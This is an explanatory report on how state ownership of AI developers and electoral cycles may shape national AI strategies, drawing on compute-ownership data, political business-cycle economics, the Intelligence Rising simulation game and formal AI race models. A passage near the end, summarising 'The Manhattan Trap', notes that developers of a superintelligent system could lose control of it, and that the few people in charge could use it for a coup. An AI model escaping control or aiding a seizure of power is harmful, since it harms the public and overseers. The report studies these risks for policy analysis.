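# How state ownership and electoral cycles shape national AI development strategies

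## What state ownership and elections could change in AI policy

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for who builds AI systems in its country, with what money and chips, and under what rules. Some governments own AI developers or direct them closely, while others leave the work to private firms. Governments also differ in whether their leaders must win a competitive election every few years. Either difference could affect how much a country spends on AI, which firms it backs, and its safety choices, meaning decisions to test, delay, restrict, secure or regulate an AI system because of the harm it could do.

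Much of the thinking about these effects is based on older industries and on simulation games such as Intelligence Rising, in which players act as governments and AI companies. Real cases in AI are recent, partly because the state's role has changed so fast.

### How AI computing moved into private hands

In 2019, a government that wanted to steer advanced AI research could begin with machines it already owned. The leading AI supercomputer that year was Summit, at the US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025, the leader was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's xAI. Summit cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars, and Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion.

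*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used public data on about 500 AI supercomputers and sorted them by owner. It classed a machine as private if a company owned it, public if a government body or university did, and mixed if it had owners from both sectors or was a private project that drew more than 25% of its funding from a government. Between 2019 and 2025, the private share of total computing performance rose from under 40% to about 80%, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. The performance of the leading government and university machines still grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, but that of the leading company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, as commercial AI products drew in investment.

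The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The trend toward private ownership is much more certain, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do, and the true public share is probably even smaller. More recent figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, are consistent with this trend. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Public bodies can still rent time on private machines. But a government that wants a say in how frontier developers (those that train models at or near the highest current level of capability) use their computers now usually has to get it from a private owner.

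### From regulation to full ownership

Regulation is the loosest tie between a state and a developer, since the government sets rules and owns nothing, but the rules can still be highly restrictive. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, treats frontier models as strategic assets that a government can withhold from other countries even though commercial firms provide them. Procurement is a closer tie, because a government that buys AI services can write conditions into the contract, and a firm that depends on the revenue has reason to accept them. A subsidy covers part of the cost of development, in cash or in kind. India's IndiaAI Mission, for example, offers domestic developers public funding and computing, as Kalash describes in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026).

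A government can own shares in a company directly or through a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund. A minority stake makes it one owner among several. Canada chose a minority stake in 2026, when it announced an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in the Toronto developer Cohere, according to BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake in Canadian tech*. A special voting share, or golden share, lets a government veto specified decisions however little of the company it owns. Such shares are rare in the US and more common in Europe, S&P Global notes.

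In a public-private partnership, government and firms share money, risk and decisions while the firms stay private. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a plan for a US-led partnership with allies that would have priority access to most advanced chips and carry out most frontier training runs. The strongest form of state involvement is owning the developer outright, or nearly so. The US moved partway towards this after the 2008 crash, when it invested nearly $50 billion in General Motors for a stake of roughly 60%. It lost about $10 billion when it later sold the stake, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

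Nationalisation, in the strict sense, is the transfer of a private firm or its assets to state ownership, with or without the owners' consent. Kalash uses the word more loosely, to cover subsidies, procurement dependence and export controls as well as equity stakes, and concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun. Most of these are better described as soft nationalisation, in which the government controls private developers through contracts, reviews, licences and orders without majority ownership.

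### Ownership without control, and control without ownership

Ranking the ties in this way shows little about who is in control. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, paid entirely with money it had already awarded the company under two support programmes. According to Intel's announcement, the government got no board seat and no governance or information rights, and it agreed to vote with the board on nearly everything. The deal made the government a large shareholder, but it also gave up some of the government's hold on Intel by cancelling the claw-back and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion of earlier grants.

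U.S. Steel is the opposite case. When Japan's Nippon Steel acquired the company in 2025, the U.S. government took a single golden share. The law firm Cravath, citing media reports, says the share confers no economic benefit but carries extraordinary governance rights, including a veto over moving the headquarters. Weil, another law firm, also lists the rights to appoint a director and to block cuts in committed capital. In November 2025, President Trump used the government's rights to name a Commerce Department lawyer to the board and assigned an under secretary to exercise further powers (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*).

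Counting shareholdings is a bad way to measure control. The US government has acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, but that count does not show how many of those companies the government can direct.

### Two kinds of electoral cycle

An electoral cycle is a recurring change in policy that follows the election calendar. Economists have looked for such cycles in inflation and unemployment for half a century, and they distinguish two kinds. In an opportunistic cycle, incumbents of any party time policy to win votes. In a partisan cycle, policy changes because a party with different aims takes office.

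William Nordhaus published the standard opportunistic model in 1975. It rests on the observation, in the later words of Nordhaus (1989), that "voters care about the economy while politicians care about power". Dubois (2016), in *Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus*, boils the model down to two periods with an election at the end of the second. Output in each period depends on whether inflation surprises people:

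Y = Ȳ + γ(π − πᵉ)

Here Y is output, Ȳ its normal level, π inflation, πᵉ the inflation people expected, and γ a positive constant. Voters dislike inflation, and they dislike output below a target that is higher than the normal level. They expect inflation to stay at last period's level. They also forget, so on election day they give the first period only 1/(1 + ρ) as much weight as the second, where ρ is the rate of forgetting.

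A government that cares only about votes will reduce inflation soon after it takes office. This causes unemployment, which voters partly forget, and lowers the inflation they expect next. Shortly before the election, the government lets inflation exceed that expectation, and unemployment falls. The harmful effects come after the election. This cycle occurs only if voters dislike inflation moderately, but the faster they forget, the wider the range of dislike that produces it.

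For AI, the equivalent of low unemployment would be a visible gain before polling day, such as a new data centre or a popular product, and the equivalent of inflation would be a risk that materialises later. Some mathematical models of AI races represent a similar idea as an incumbent's time horizon. Economists recognised early that the cycle disappears if voters can see what the government is doing. In 1988, Kenneth Rogoff and Anne Sibert addressed this problem with a model in which voters are rational but learn only after a delay how competent their government is, so incumbents overspend before elections to look able. That version seems a better fit for AI safety, because voters can hardly judge a government's precautions until something goes wrong.

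Hibbs (1977) set out the partisan theory in *Political Parties and Macroeconomic Policy*. In data from 12 West European and North American countries, he found lower unemployment and higher inflation where the left governed regularly, and the reverse where centre and right parties dominated. Quarterly figures for the US and Britain showed that unemployment gradually fell under Democratic and Labour governments and rose under Republican and Conservative ones. He estimated that a change of party took 16 quarters to have its full effect in Britain and well over 100 in the US, far longer than any presidency. So although a new government can rewrite policy in its first week, the results may take years to appear.

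Hibbs also tested Nordhaus's pattern on the American data and found no significant result. Among other early tests, Dubois lists about as many that found the opportunistic cycle as did not. In *Political Parties and the Business Cycle in the United States, 1948—1984*, Alesina and Sachs (1986) instead based their model on a systematic difference between the two parties' monetary policies. The economic record therefore gives somewhat more reason to expect AI policy to change after a transfer of power than to expect incumbents to adjust it before an election.

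### Why an order is easier to reverse than a statute

How much a new government can undo depends on the legal form of the policies it inherits. In the US, passing or repealing a statute takes a majority in both houses of Congress and, normally, the president's signature. A president can issue an executive order alone, and the next president can cancel it the same way. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to tell workers they need not join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked George W. Bush's in 2009.

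Presidents leave most of their predecessors' orders in place, so the ease of reversal can be overstated. *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017) studied revocations between 1937 and 2013 and found that an order's survival depends on both its own features and the later political climate. Orders that have already moved money, land or staff are also harder to undo in practice. A president can withdraw a requirement to test AI models with one signature, but revoking an order to build data centres does not remove the finished ones. If this holds for AI, a change of party is more likely to undo safety rules than the building programmes they are meant to govern.

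### Five claims and what would count as evidence

Debates about AI policy contain five claims that the cases of China, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States can help to test:

1. A change of government breaks safety policies and agreements.
2. Incumbents time AI policy to elections.
3. State ownership makes developers easier to direct.
4. State ownership makes development safer.
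5. Governments without competitive elections pursue steadier strategies.

If changes of government shape AI policy, that policy should follow a partisan cycle. The case for this would be stronger if a new government revoked a testing rule or dropped an international commitment soon after taking office, for reasons that match its party's programme. It would be weaker if a safety institute got a new name but kept its staff, budget and work. If the old government was already retreating from such policies, the election had less effect than it seems.

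The effect of election timing is harder to establish. A bill delayed until after an election may be late for other reasons. Showing that the election caused the delay would take either the same pattern over several elections and under different parties, or a statement from an official or in an internal document that the election was the reason.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told BetaKit that the Cohere investment gives the country "a seat at the table to control and build this technology". The Intel agreement is a reason not to assume that a state shareholding brings such control. Useful evidence that ownership makes developers easier to direct would be a case where the government and the developer disagreed, and the developer gave way because of the state's shares. That case would still need to be compared with state-aligned firms, which have mostly private owners but follow government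 priorities because of funding, contracts, licences or political pressure.

Informal government pressure on companies leaves few records. In November 2026, the board of the chipmaker Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after it had let him go. Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* mentions alleged lobbying by the White House, which had no stake in the company. Sen's *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia* reports that Huang denied that Trump had pressured the board. If the allegation is true, the government got the outcome it wanted without ownership, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it is.

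People disagree most about safety. The partnership plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* is based partly on the hope of weakening the race dynamic, in which each developer or state cuts precautions for fear that a rival will get there first. A joint project with a clear lead would have less reason to hurry. On this view, it would also keep higher safety and security standards than private companies do, though no such project exists to test that prediction. The drawbacks, according to the paper, are that the partnership would be more bureaucratic and might reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one.

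Kalash expects ownership to have the opposite effect, because a state that holds part of an AI company may be less willing to investigate it or make it pay for harm. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute made a similar point to CBS News, comparing the state to a referee with a stake in the teams. Settling the question would require comparing state-owned and private developers on the same measures, such as tests before release, delays on safety grounds, security breaches and accidents. State-owned developers may well disclose less, and a lack of recorded incidents can result from either good practice or secrecy.

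A government without competitive elections does not have to plan AI policy around a vote or an opposition that might win it, so its strategy may be steadier. Its policy can still change when its leader changes direction or the economy weakens. A fair test would count AI policy reversals in states with and without competitive elections over the same years. A steady strategy is not necessarily a careful one, since a government can keep a reckless policy for a decade.

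### Why cause is hard to establish

Hibbs had data on 12 countries and long runs of quarterly unemployment figures, and economists with data of that quality still disagreed about the opportunistic cycle. AI offers far fewer countries and elections to compare. The US held about 75% of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset in March 2025, and China held about 15%. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* estimates that the two countries account for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models. The US has held only one presidential election since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A single transfer of power cannot show a cycle, and its effects are hard to separate from those of the new models, rivals and incidents that arrived in the same months.

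Differences in state ownership and elections also tend to occur together. The UAE has state-owned developers and no competitive elections for its national leadership, while the US has private developers and competitive elections. If their safety choices differ, a simple comparison cannot show whether the cause was ownership, elections, wealth, size or alliances. Countries that combine these features differently are more informative. China has no competitive national elections but many developers with mostly private owners. Canada is a democracy that has chosen to buy a stake in one of its developers, though too recently to see an effect. Otherwise, the best evidence comes from comparing what a government planned before an election or share purchase with what it did afterwards, and from the reasons its officials gave for each decision.

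## Intelligence Rising and other simulation games

Nobody can rerun a US election to see what a different result would have done, but different groups can play a simulation game from the same starting position. Players act as governments and companies and respond to the consequences of their moves, which a facilitator announces. The drawback is that a game's results depend partly on its rules. For example, a game with a rule that replaces the US president every few years will tend to show American policy changing every few years.

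Intelligence Rising, the best-documented game about AI strategy, grew out of a role-play exercise that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge tried in 2017. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., *Futures*, 2025) reports what three facilitators learned from 43 sessions. In these games, China could nationalise AI companies more easily than the United States could, US elections disrupted agreements, and China kept a steadier course. People make much the same claims about real governments, so it matters how much of each result came from the players.

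### How a game works

The four teams are the United States, China and two technology companies, usually an American one such as Alphabet or Microsoft and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an early version with eight players. Each state had a president and a defence chief, and each company had a chief executive and a head of its AI lab.

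Each turn represents two years. Teams begin by negotiating, then pick two policy actions each and assign their AI researchers to projects. A policy action can be almost anything, such as a new law, a treaty offer, a cyber attack or a recruitment campaign. With only two per turn, a government has to decide which problems to ignore. Teams commit to their moves without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator then works out all the results together. Teams can also act in secret, and the facilitator resolves those moves privately. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for new players, requires at least one of the two policy actions to be public.

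The facilitator rolls several six-sided dice to determine whether a move works, and each five or six counts as a success. If one success is enough, rolling three dice gives about a 70% chance. Four scores record a team's strength: hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget.

Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which advances a team needs before it can attempt others. One branch covers language and models of the world, and the other covers systems that learn by acting in increasingly complex environments. Advances unlock products, which earn money, and capabilities, such as automated propaganda, which add to a team's power. At the fourth and last level, teams can build what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It can be either artificial general intelligence (AGI),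 which in the game means a single system that pursues goals, or a broad collection of AI services.

A team wins if it develops transformative AI safely, or if one of its scores stays three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if anyone builds transformative AI without enough safety measures, or if global stability, a number all the teams share, falls to zero.

The US holds a presidential election every two turns, which represent four years, and a dice roll determines the winner. A game lasts four to six turns, so it includes two or three elections. A full session takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*.

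### Who played, and what the facilitators recorded

The 43 games took place between September 2020 and July 2024. Shahar Avin facilitated 20 of them, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, sometimes together. All three also helped design the game and wrote the study with Alexander Saeri, who did not facilitate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this gave the facilitators several chances to steer the stories.

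Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk, and drew 20 to 60 people each. Twenty-one games were held in the UK, seven in the US, seven in Belgium, Sweden, France and Singapore combined, and eight entirely online. At least 39 included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so. The players therefore knew a good deal about AI, but they may not have known much about how Beijing makes decisions, and no session took place in China.

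After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing the main events and ranking eleven themes by prominence, including agreements, military threats, espionage and competition for researchers. Facilitators completed the form for 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, they also wrote a report for the client. To prepare the study, Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from the games that facilitator had run. Each then listed his answers to three questions, on lessons for policymakers, recurring storylines and how his own views had changed. The three facilitators then worked together to sort their answers into groups.

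This is a sensible way to collect the memories of three experienced facilitators, but it produces phrases such as "in most games" and "a large minority of games" rather than counts. Their memories also aren't independent, because they had been sharing lessons for years. If all three came to believe that elections wreck agreements, one of them may have noticed it first and told the others.

### Why nationalisation was easier for China

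In most sessions of the game, governments worked through companies by backing or funding them, buying their services or forming partnerships. The two states competed directly in a large minority of games, which often required nationalisation because companies had most of the research capacity. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use "nationalisation" for public-private partnerships as well as complete takeovers, so the share of games with direct competition does not show how often governments seized companies.

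In the games, full nationalisation was easier for China, while partnerships between companies and the government were more common in the US. American teams that attempted a complete takeover typically did so late in the game. US companies generally aligned with their government but often wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation. They also acted without its knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did.

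The facilitators created much of this difference by setting extra checks that an American team had to pass to nationalise a company. For example, if a takeover had a two-in-three chance of success, one further check with the same odds would lower that chance to four in nine, so the takeover would usually fail. The facilitators also admit that they resolved nationalisation in slightly different ways, which makes their games harder to compare.

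It is reasonable for a game to include extra checks on takeovers in the US, because a president has to deal with Congress, courts and shareholders. But these checks are an assumption built into the game, so finding that takeovers were harder in the US when it was played is not further evidence that they would be harder in reality.

The companies' behaviour is more interesting because the rules did not dictate it. A Tencent team could win on its own, and it could keep secrets from the Chinese government as easily as Alphabet could from the US government. Yet the Chinese company and government acted in effect as one player, so closely that the facilitators describe nationalisation in China as often implicit from the start. The players were portraying a state-aligned firm, and the government got what it wanted without owning it.

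Tencent's obedience in the games is good evidence of what a mostly European and American group of AI specialists believed about China in the early 2020s, but it only weakly supports the claim that Tencent, or Chinese firms in general, really are easier to direct. People who had read that Chinese technology companies obey the party would play Tencent that way whether or not it was true. The study's own explanation also relies on earlier published work about China.

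### What the dice did to American policy

According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, US teams were preoccupied with elections, and swings from a Democratic to a Republican president disrupted agreements. How much freedom the US gave its AI companies often depended on the president's party and could change abruptly after an election. This is the kind of partisan cycle Hibbs described for unemployment, except that in the game a new president's policy takes effect at once.

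The game's fixed election calendar and dice rolls determined how often power changed hands. If each party has an even chance at every election, the presidency will change party at least once in three-quarters of games with two elections and seven-eighths of games with three. These rates are reasonably consistent with recent American politics, in which the White House changed party after each of the last three presidential elections. But because the game's design largely sets these rates, the frequency of disruption is weak evidence about the strength of agreements. Players did control what a new president did with inherited commitments.

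One weakness in the evidence on that narrower point is that even American players were poor at portraying a president from the other party. A player who thinks the other party is reckless will probably play its president that way, and may tear up a treaty that a real president would have kept, renamed or quietly neglected. Thrower's work on executive orders showed that real presidents leave most of their predecessors' orders in place. The facilitators also singled out disruption only in transitions from a Democrat to a Republican. The case for a partisan cycle would be stronger if it also showed what happened to a Republican president's agreements when a Democrat won.

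One online game shows how company decisions, state strategy and elections can affect one another. Over about six years, the US team persuaded China, Tencent and Alphabet to stop most work on more capable AI and concentrate on safety. Meanwhile, China built up a commanding lead in cyber power. To catch up, the US team let Alphabet break the agreement by researching cyber weapons. Alphabet went further and openly started work towards AGI. A populist won the next presidential election, largely because of the resulting crisis, and China attacked Alphabet's headquarters. When the Americans offered to submit to a Chinese-led coalition, the facilitator gave them poor odds because the populist was now president, and the dice roll failed.

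In that game, the agreement failed before the election, when a company broke it with some encouragement from the government that had proposed it. The election then made a settlement harder. Anyone who recorded only the new president and the lack of an agreement would wrongly conclude that the election caused the failure.

Safety policies can also fade without a change of party. The facilitators noticed that teams which took strong action on AI safety early sometimes moved on to other goals in later turns. A team has only two policy actions every two years, so it cannot keep returning to the same subject. Real governments have more capacity, but their attention is limited too. The study does not compare how often safety policies faded after a change of party with how often they faded after an incumbent's victory, so it does not establish that elections caused the fading.

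The game is even less informative about opportunistic cycles. AI was a political issue from the first or second turn, but it decided US presidential elections in only a few games, and only near the end. If AI policy rarely changes the result, a president has little to gain from timing it well, though how much real voters care about AI in 2026 is a separate question. The American teams' preoccupation with elections does suggest that elections take up attention even when they are not about AI.

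### Why China looked steadier

Players portrayed China as the steadier of the two states, with longer plans and fewer reversals. But the Chinese team apparently faced nothing like the American election. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe an election roll for the US and no equivalent for China. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* mentions no domestic political check on either state.

Every four years, a dice roll could require the American team to play as a different government, while the Chinese team carried on as before. This would make China look steadier even if the players on both teams were equally patient. But real Chinese leaders have to deal with rivals within the party and with succession. The person who played China in the online game said afterwards that he had probably thought too much about China's reputation abroad, whereas real Chinese politicians care more about keeping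 their positions at home.

Designers could correct this fairly easily. *AGI development role playing game*, a player-made variant of Intelligence Rising, gives every group, including the Chinese government, weaknesses that limit its actions. A version closer to the American rule would have China roll every two turns for a succession struggle, a purge or a financial crisis. If China still kept to its plans more often than the US did, the result would be informative.

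The Chinese team's steadiness did not make it cautious, either. When only two American companies were left in a race and both were neglecting safety, China was the state more likely to respond with a military attack.

### Why nobody waited

No team in the study delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern. This is the most worrying result, and it appears to apply to both governments and companies, regardless of who had won the last election.

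Part of the explanation is the game's win condition. For a player who cares only about winning, a rival's victory and a global catastrophe are equally bad. Once a rival is about to finish, even a small chance of deploying safely is better than waiting, because waiting means certain defeat. The game also ends after a few rounds, so a patient team may run out of time to win. A real government would still exist the following year, and would presumably prefer second place to a catastrophe.

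The players' choices also contributed to the outcome. Companies put most of their researchers into capabilities, tried to get governments to pay for safety work, and hurried to fill the gaps in it at the end, though they could have started earlier. In the online game, China spent years checking its system before deploying it fully, but only in the closing story, after it had defeated everyone else. This timing fits the idea of a race dynamic.

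If the 43 games were independent and the facilitators remembered all of them correctly, finding no cases among them would put the true rate below about 7%, with 95% confidence. For the 17 games with forms, the upper limit would be about 16%. Both figures apply only to people playing under these rules.

Several teams often reach transformative AI on the final turn. Each then rolls separately for safety, and one failure is enough to cause a bad ending. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all are safe is 64% with two systems and 51% with three. Under this rule, a government that merged three projects into one would raise the chance of safety from 51% to 80%, even if its laboratory were no more careful than the companies it replaced. The case for a single US-led partnership also depends on having fewer projects. But the separate rolls treat each system's failure as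 independent, and they leave out the possibility that a merged project would be worse run.

### Which results came from the players

The table separates what the game supplied from what players chose to do.

| Result | Supplied by the rules or facilitators | Supplied by the players |
|---|---|---|
| Full nationalisation was easier for China | Extra checks on US takeovers | Whether and when to attempt one |
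| Chinese companies sided with their government | The choice of teams | Acting as one bloc when each could win alone |
| US elections disrupted agreements | The election calendar and the dice | How a new president treated old commitments |
| China was steadier | Elections for the US only | Longer plans |
| No team delayed deployment | A short game that rewards finishing first | Leaving safety work until late |

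The earlier games ran under different rules, so they offer a rough check. Avin and colleagues drew on more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. For the first two years, players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, and the facilitator decided what happened. The paper describes no election rule. Even so, players in almost all games kept pursuing more advanced AI with all the resources they could spare, including when earlier advances had proved dangerous. Cooperation on safety worked best when it started early or when players recognised a common threat.

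Players therefore showed an urge to race with and without scheduled elections. This finding deserves more confidence than those about elections or Chinese steadiness, which come from games with the election rule. However, the same small group of designers reported on both versions.

### Other exercises

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, drew partly on tabletop exercises, and the group also runs a game based on it. In the written scenario, China's leadership nationalises AI research in 2026, while the US keeps its leading developer private and relies on contracts and oversight. Intelligence Rising contains the same contrast. The agreement between the two is weak evidence for the contrast, because Western specialists on AI risk wrote it into both.

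The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, has used "Day After" exercises since the 1990s, first for nuclear and cyber crises and more recently for advanced AI. Participants advise the US government during an imagined future crisis, then return to the present and discuss what would have prepared the government better. This format suits questions about emergency powers over developers, since participants must say what powers they would want the government to have. It is less suited to comparing political systems, because all participants advise the same government.

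### How far to trust a game

Avin and colleagues support the use of role-play by citing research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on forecasting decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices both did badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position, while groups that acted out the roles and dealt with each other predicted the real decisions much more accurately. A government negotiating with an AI company is a conflict of this sort, so players might well be able to predict how the bargaining will go by acting it out.

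That research concerned conflicts whose outcomes were known, so the researchers could check the forecasts against what happened, but nobody can yet do that for forecasts about transformative AI. The same paper also cites evidence that people given identical information reach different judgements depending on the role they play. The designers deliberately sped up technical progress, partly to make the sessions more dramatic, so governments in the game may have less time to react than real governments would.

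Gruetzemacher told Axios in March 2025 that race conditions are "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States", and that this was happening after that January's change of president. All 43 games ended before the change, so the remark could count as a successful forecast. It would be a modest one, because anyone who had read the two parties' statements on AI could have predicted a change of policy without the games.

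Some policy papers cite results from games as evidence. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence would be self-defeating, cites Intelligence Rising to support the view that a state falling behind might attack first. In the game, second place counts as a loss, so the runner-up has a strong incentive to attack. Readers who see the finding only in a list of evidence cannot tell that the game's scoring encourages this result.

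A better test of the election effect would be simple to design but would require many more games. Facilitators could run half their games with the election rule and half without it, give China a political check in some of each, and record after each session whether agreements survived. Even if agreements collapsed in 60% of games with elections and only 30% of games without them, detecting such a large effect reliably would take about 42 games of each kind, roughly twice as many in total as the three facilitators ran in four years.

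## Mathematical models of AI races and election timing

Mathematical models make their assumptions explicit, so readers can change one and see how the result changes, but they omit most real-world detail. The standard models of AI races leave out ownership and elections, and the economic models of elections don't include AI races. Both are still useful because they show which parts of the arguments about state projects and short-sighted politicians follow from simple premises and which need further assumptions.

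### The basic race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams, which could be companies or states, competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

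The parameter μ measures how much ability matters relative to risk-taking. When μ is small, the teams are closely matched and a weak one can win by cutting precautions, but when μ is large, the most capable team usually wins even if others take more risks.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors found that the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own, depends on what the teams know.

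If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same level of precautions, s = μ/(en), capped at 1. A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, which matters more when enmity is high. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if that team wins, which happens one time in n. The added risk therefore deters each team less when there are more teams.

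If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. When the leader's safety is s, the second team could overtake by setting its own safety Δ lower, for an expected payoff of s − Δ. Letting the leader win would give it (1 − e)s. The two payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e, and if the leader chose more safety than that, the second team would do better by overtaking.

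With μ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The comparisons between the percentages are more useful than the percentages themselves, which are not forecasts because nobody knows the real value of μ or e. More teams and more enmity both add risk. Risk also rises when teams have some information about capabilities rather than none, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues.

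### What merging national developers would change

The model gives a formal argument for a single national project. Suppose four of the five teams are American companies, the fifth is Chinese, and the US government merges the four companies into one state project. At e = 1, the risk falls from 80% to 50% if the teams have no information, and from 83% to 67% if they have some.

However, a domestic merger can't reduce the number of teams to one, because the Chinese team would remain. In this model, a team with no rivals would have no reason to cut precautions, so its risk would be zero. Going from five teams to two removes 17 to 30 percentage points of risk, and going from two to one would remove the remaining 50 to 67.

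The merger may also change enmity. The model assigns every team the same level of enmity, e, but American companies probably mind each other's success less than Washington minds Beijing's. If a takeover turned a race among five moderately hostile teams (e = 0.5) into one between two bitterly hostile states (e = 1), the risk with full information would fall only from 67.2% to 66.7%, because the added enmity would cancel almost all the benefit of having fewer teams.

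On the other hand, the model probably understates a merged project's capability. It draws that capability from the same range as any single company's, although four companies' chips and researchers should achieve more together. With full information and e = 1, a lead of 0.3 supports a safety level of 0.3, and a lead of 0.6 supports 0.6. A government that used its extra resources to extend its lead could therefore be more careful, if it chose to use the lead for safety.

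In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable withholds a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But when enmity is high, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous.

Merging teams can even increase the risk. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters a great deal, the reckless teams are the weak ones, and they rarely win against many competitors. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two.

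A state project in the model has the same payoffs as a company and makes the same choices, so any safety it gains comes from having fewer competitors or a longer lead, not from public ownership itself. Representing governments as more careful than companies would require a separate assumption.

### Luck and secrecy

In the basic model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. With two states whose scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

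P = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m is decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead brings victory. A lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time when m = 5, 73% when m = 10 and almost always when m = 100. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners is more likely to succeed. Decisiveness also determines whether secrecy makes a race safer. When states can see each other's capabilities, those that are far apart relax and those that are close together race harder. When they can't, a state that believes it is behind may gamble. With μ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, after which secrecy is safer.

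The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the US discovered its mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

Ownership could matter here, though Emery-Xu and colleagues do not discuss it. A company that sells access to its models shows rivals roughly what they can do, whereas a classified state project hides its capabilities. Nationalisation could therefore turn an open race into a secret one. On these results, secrecy would make outcomes worse while progress is uncertain and better near the finish, though it may not be possible to tell when the finish is near.

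Most of their historical examples are government programmes, and these were not notably cautious. The Manhattan Project carried out the first atomic test while Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, though their calculations suggested this was improbable.

In another version of the model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Both states then take fewer precautions, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. This version is closer to AI, where the runner-up is unlikely to shut down its systems.

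### Why a state-led race might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman assume, as supporters of a US government project do, that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task) would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. They don't defend these premises, but argue that anyone who accepts them should expect a race to go badly.

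A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack before the project finishes. Keeping spies out gives it more reason to use force, because it can't keep pace by stealing the research. A state project would probably put everything in one secure place, which would also make it easier to destroy in a single attack. The developers could also lose control of a system strong enough to defeat any army. Even if they keep control, the few people in charge would have as large an advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup easier.

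Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. (By the usual convention, their table prints the last two payoffs the wrong way round, which would make holding back the best choice in every case.)

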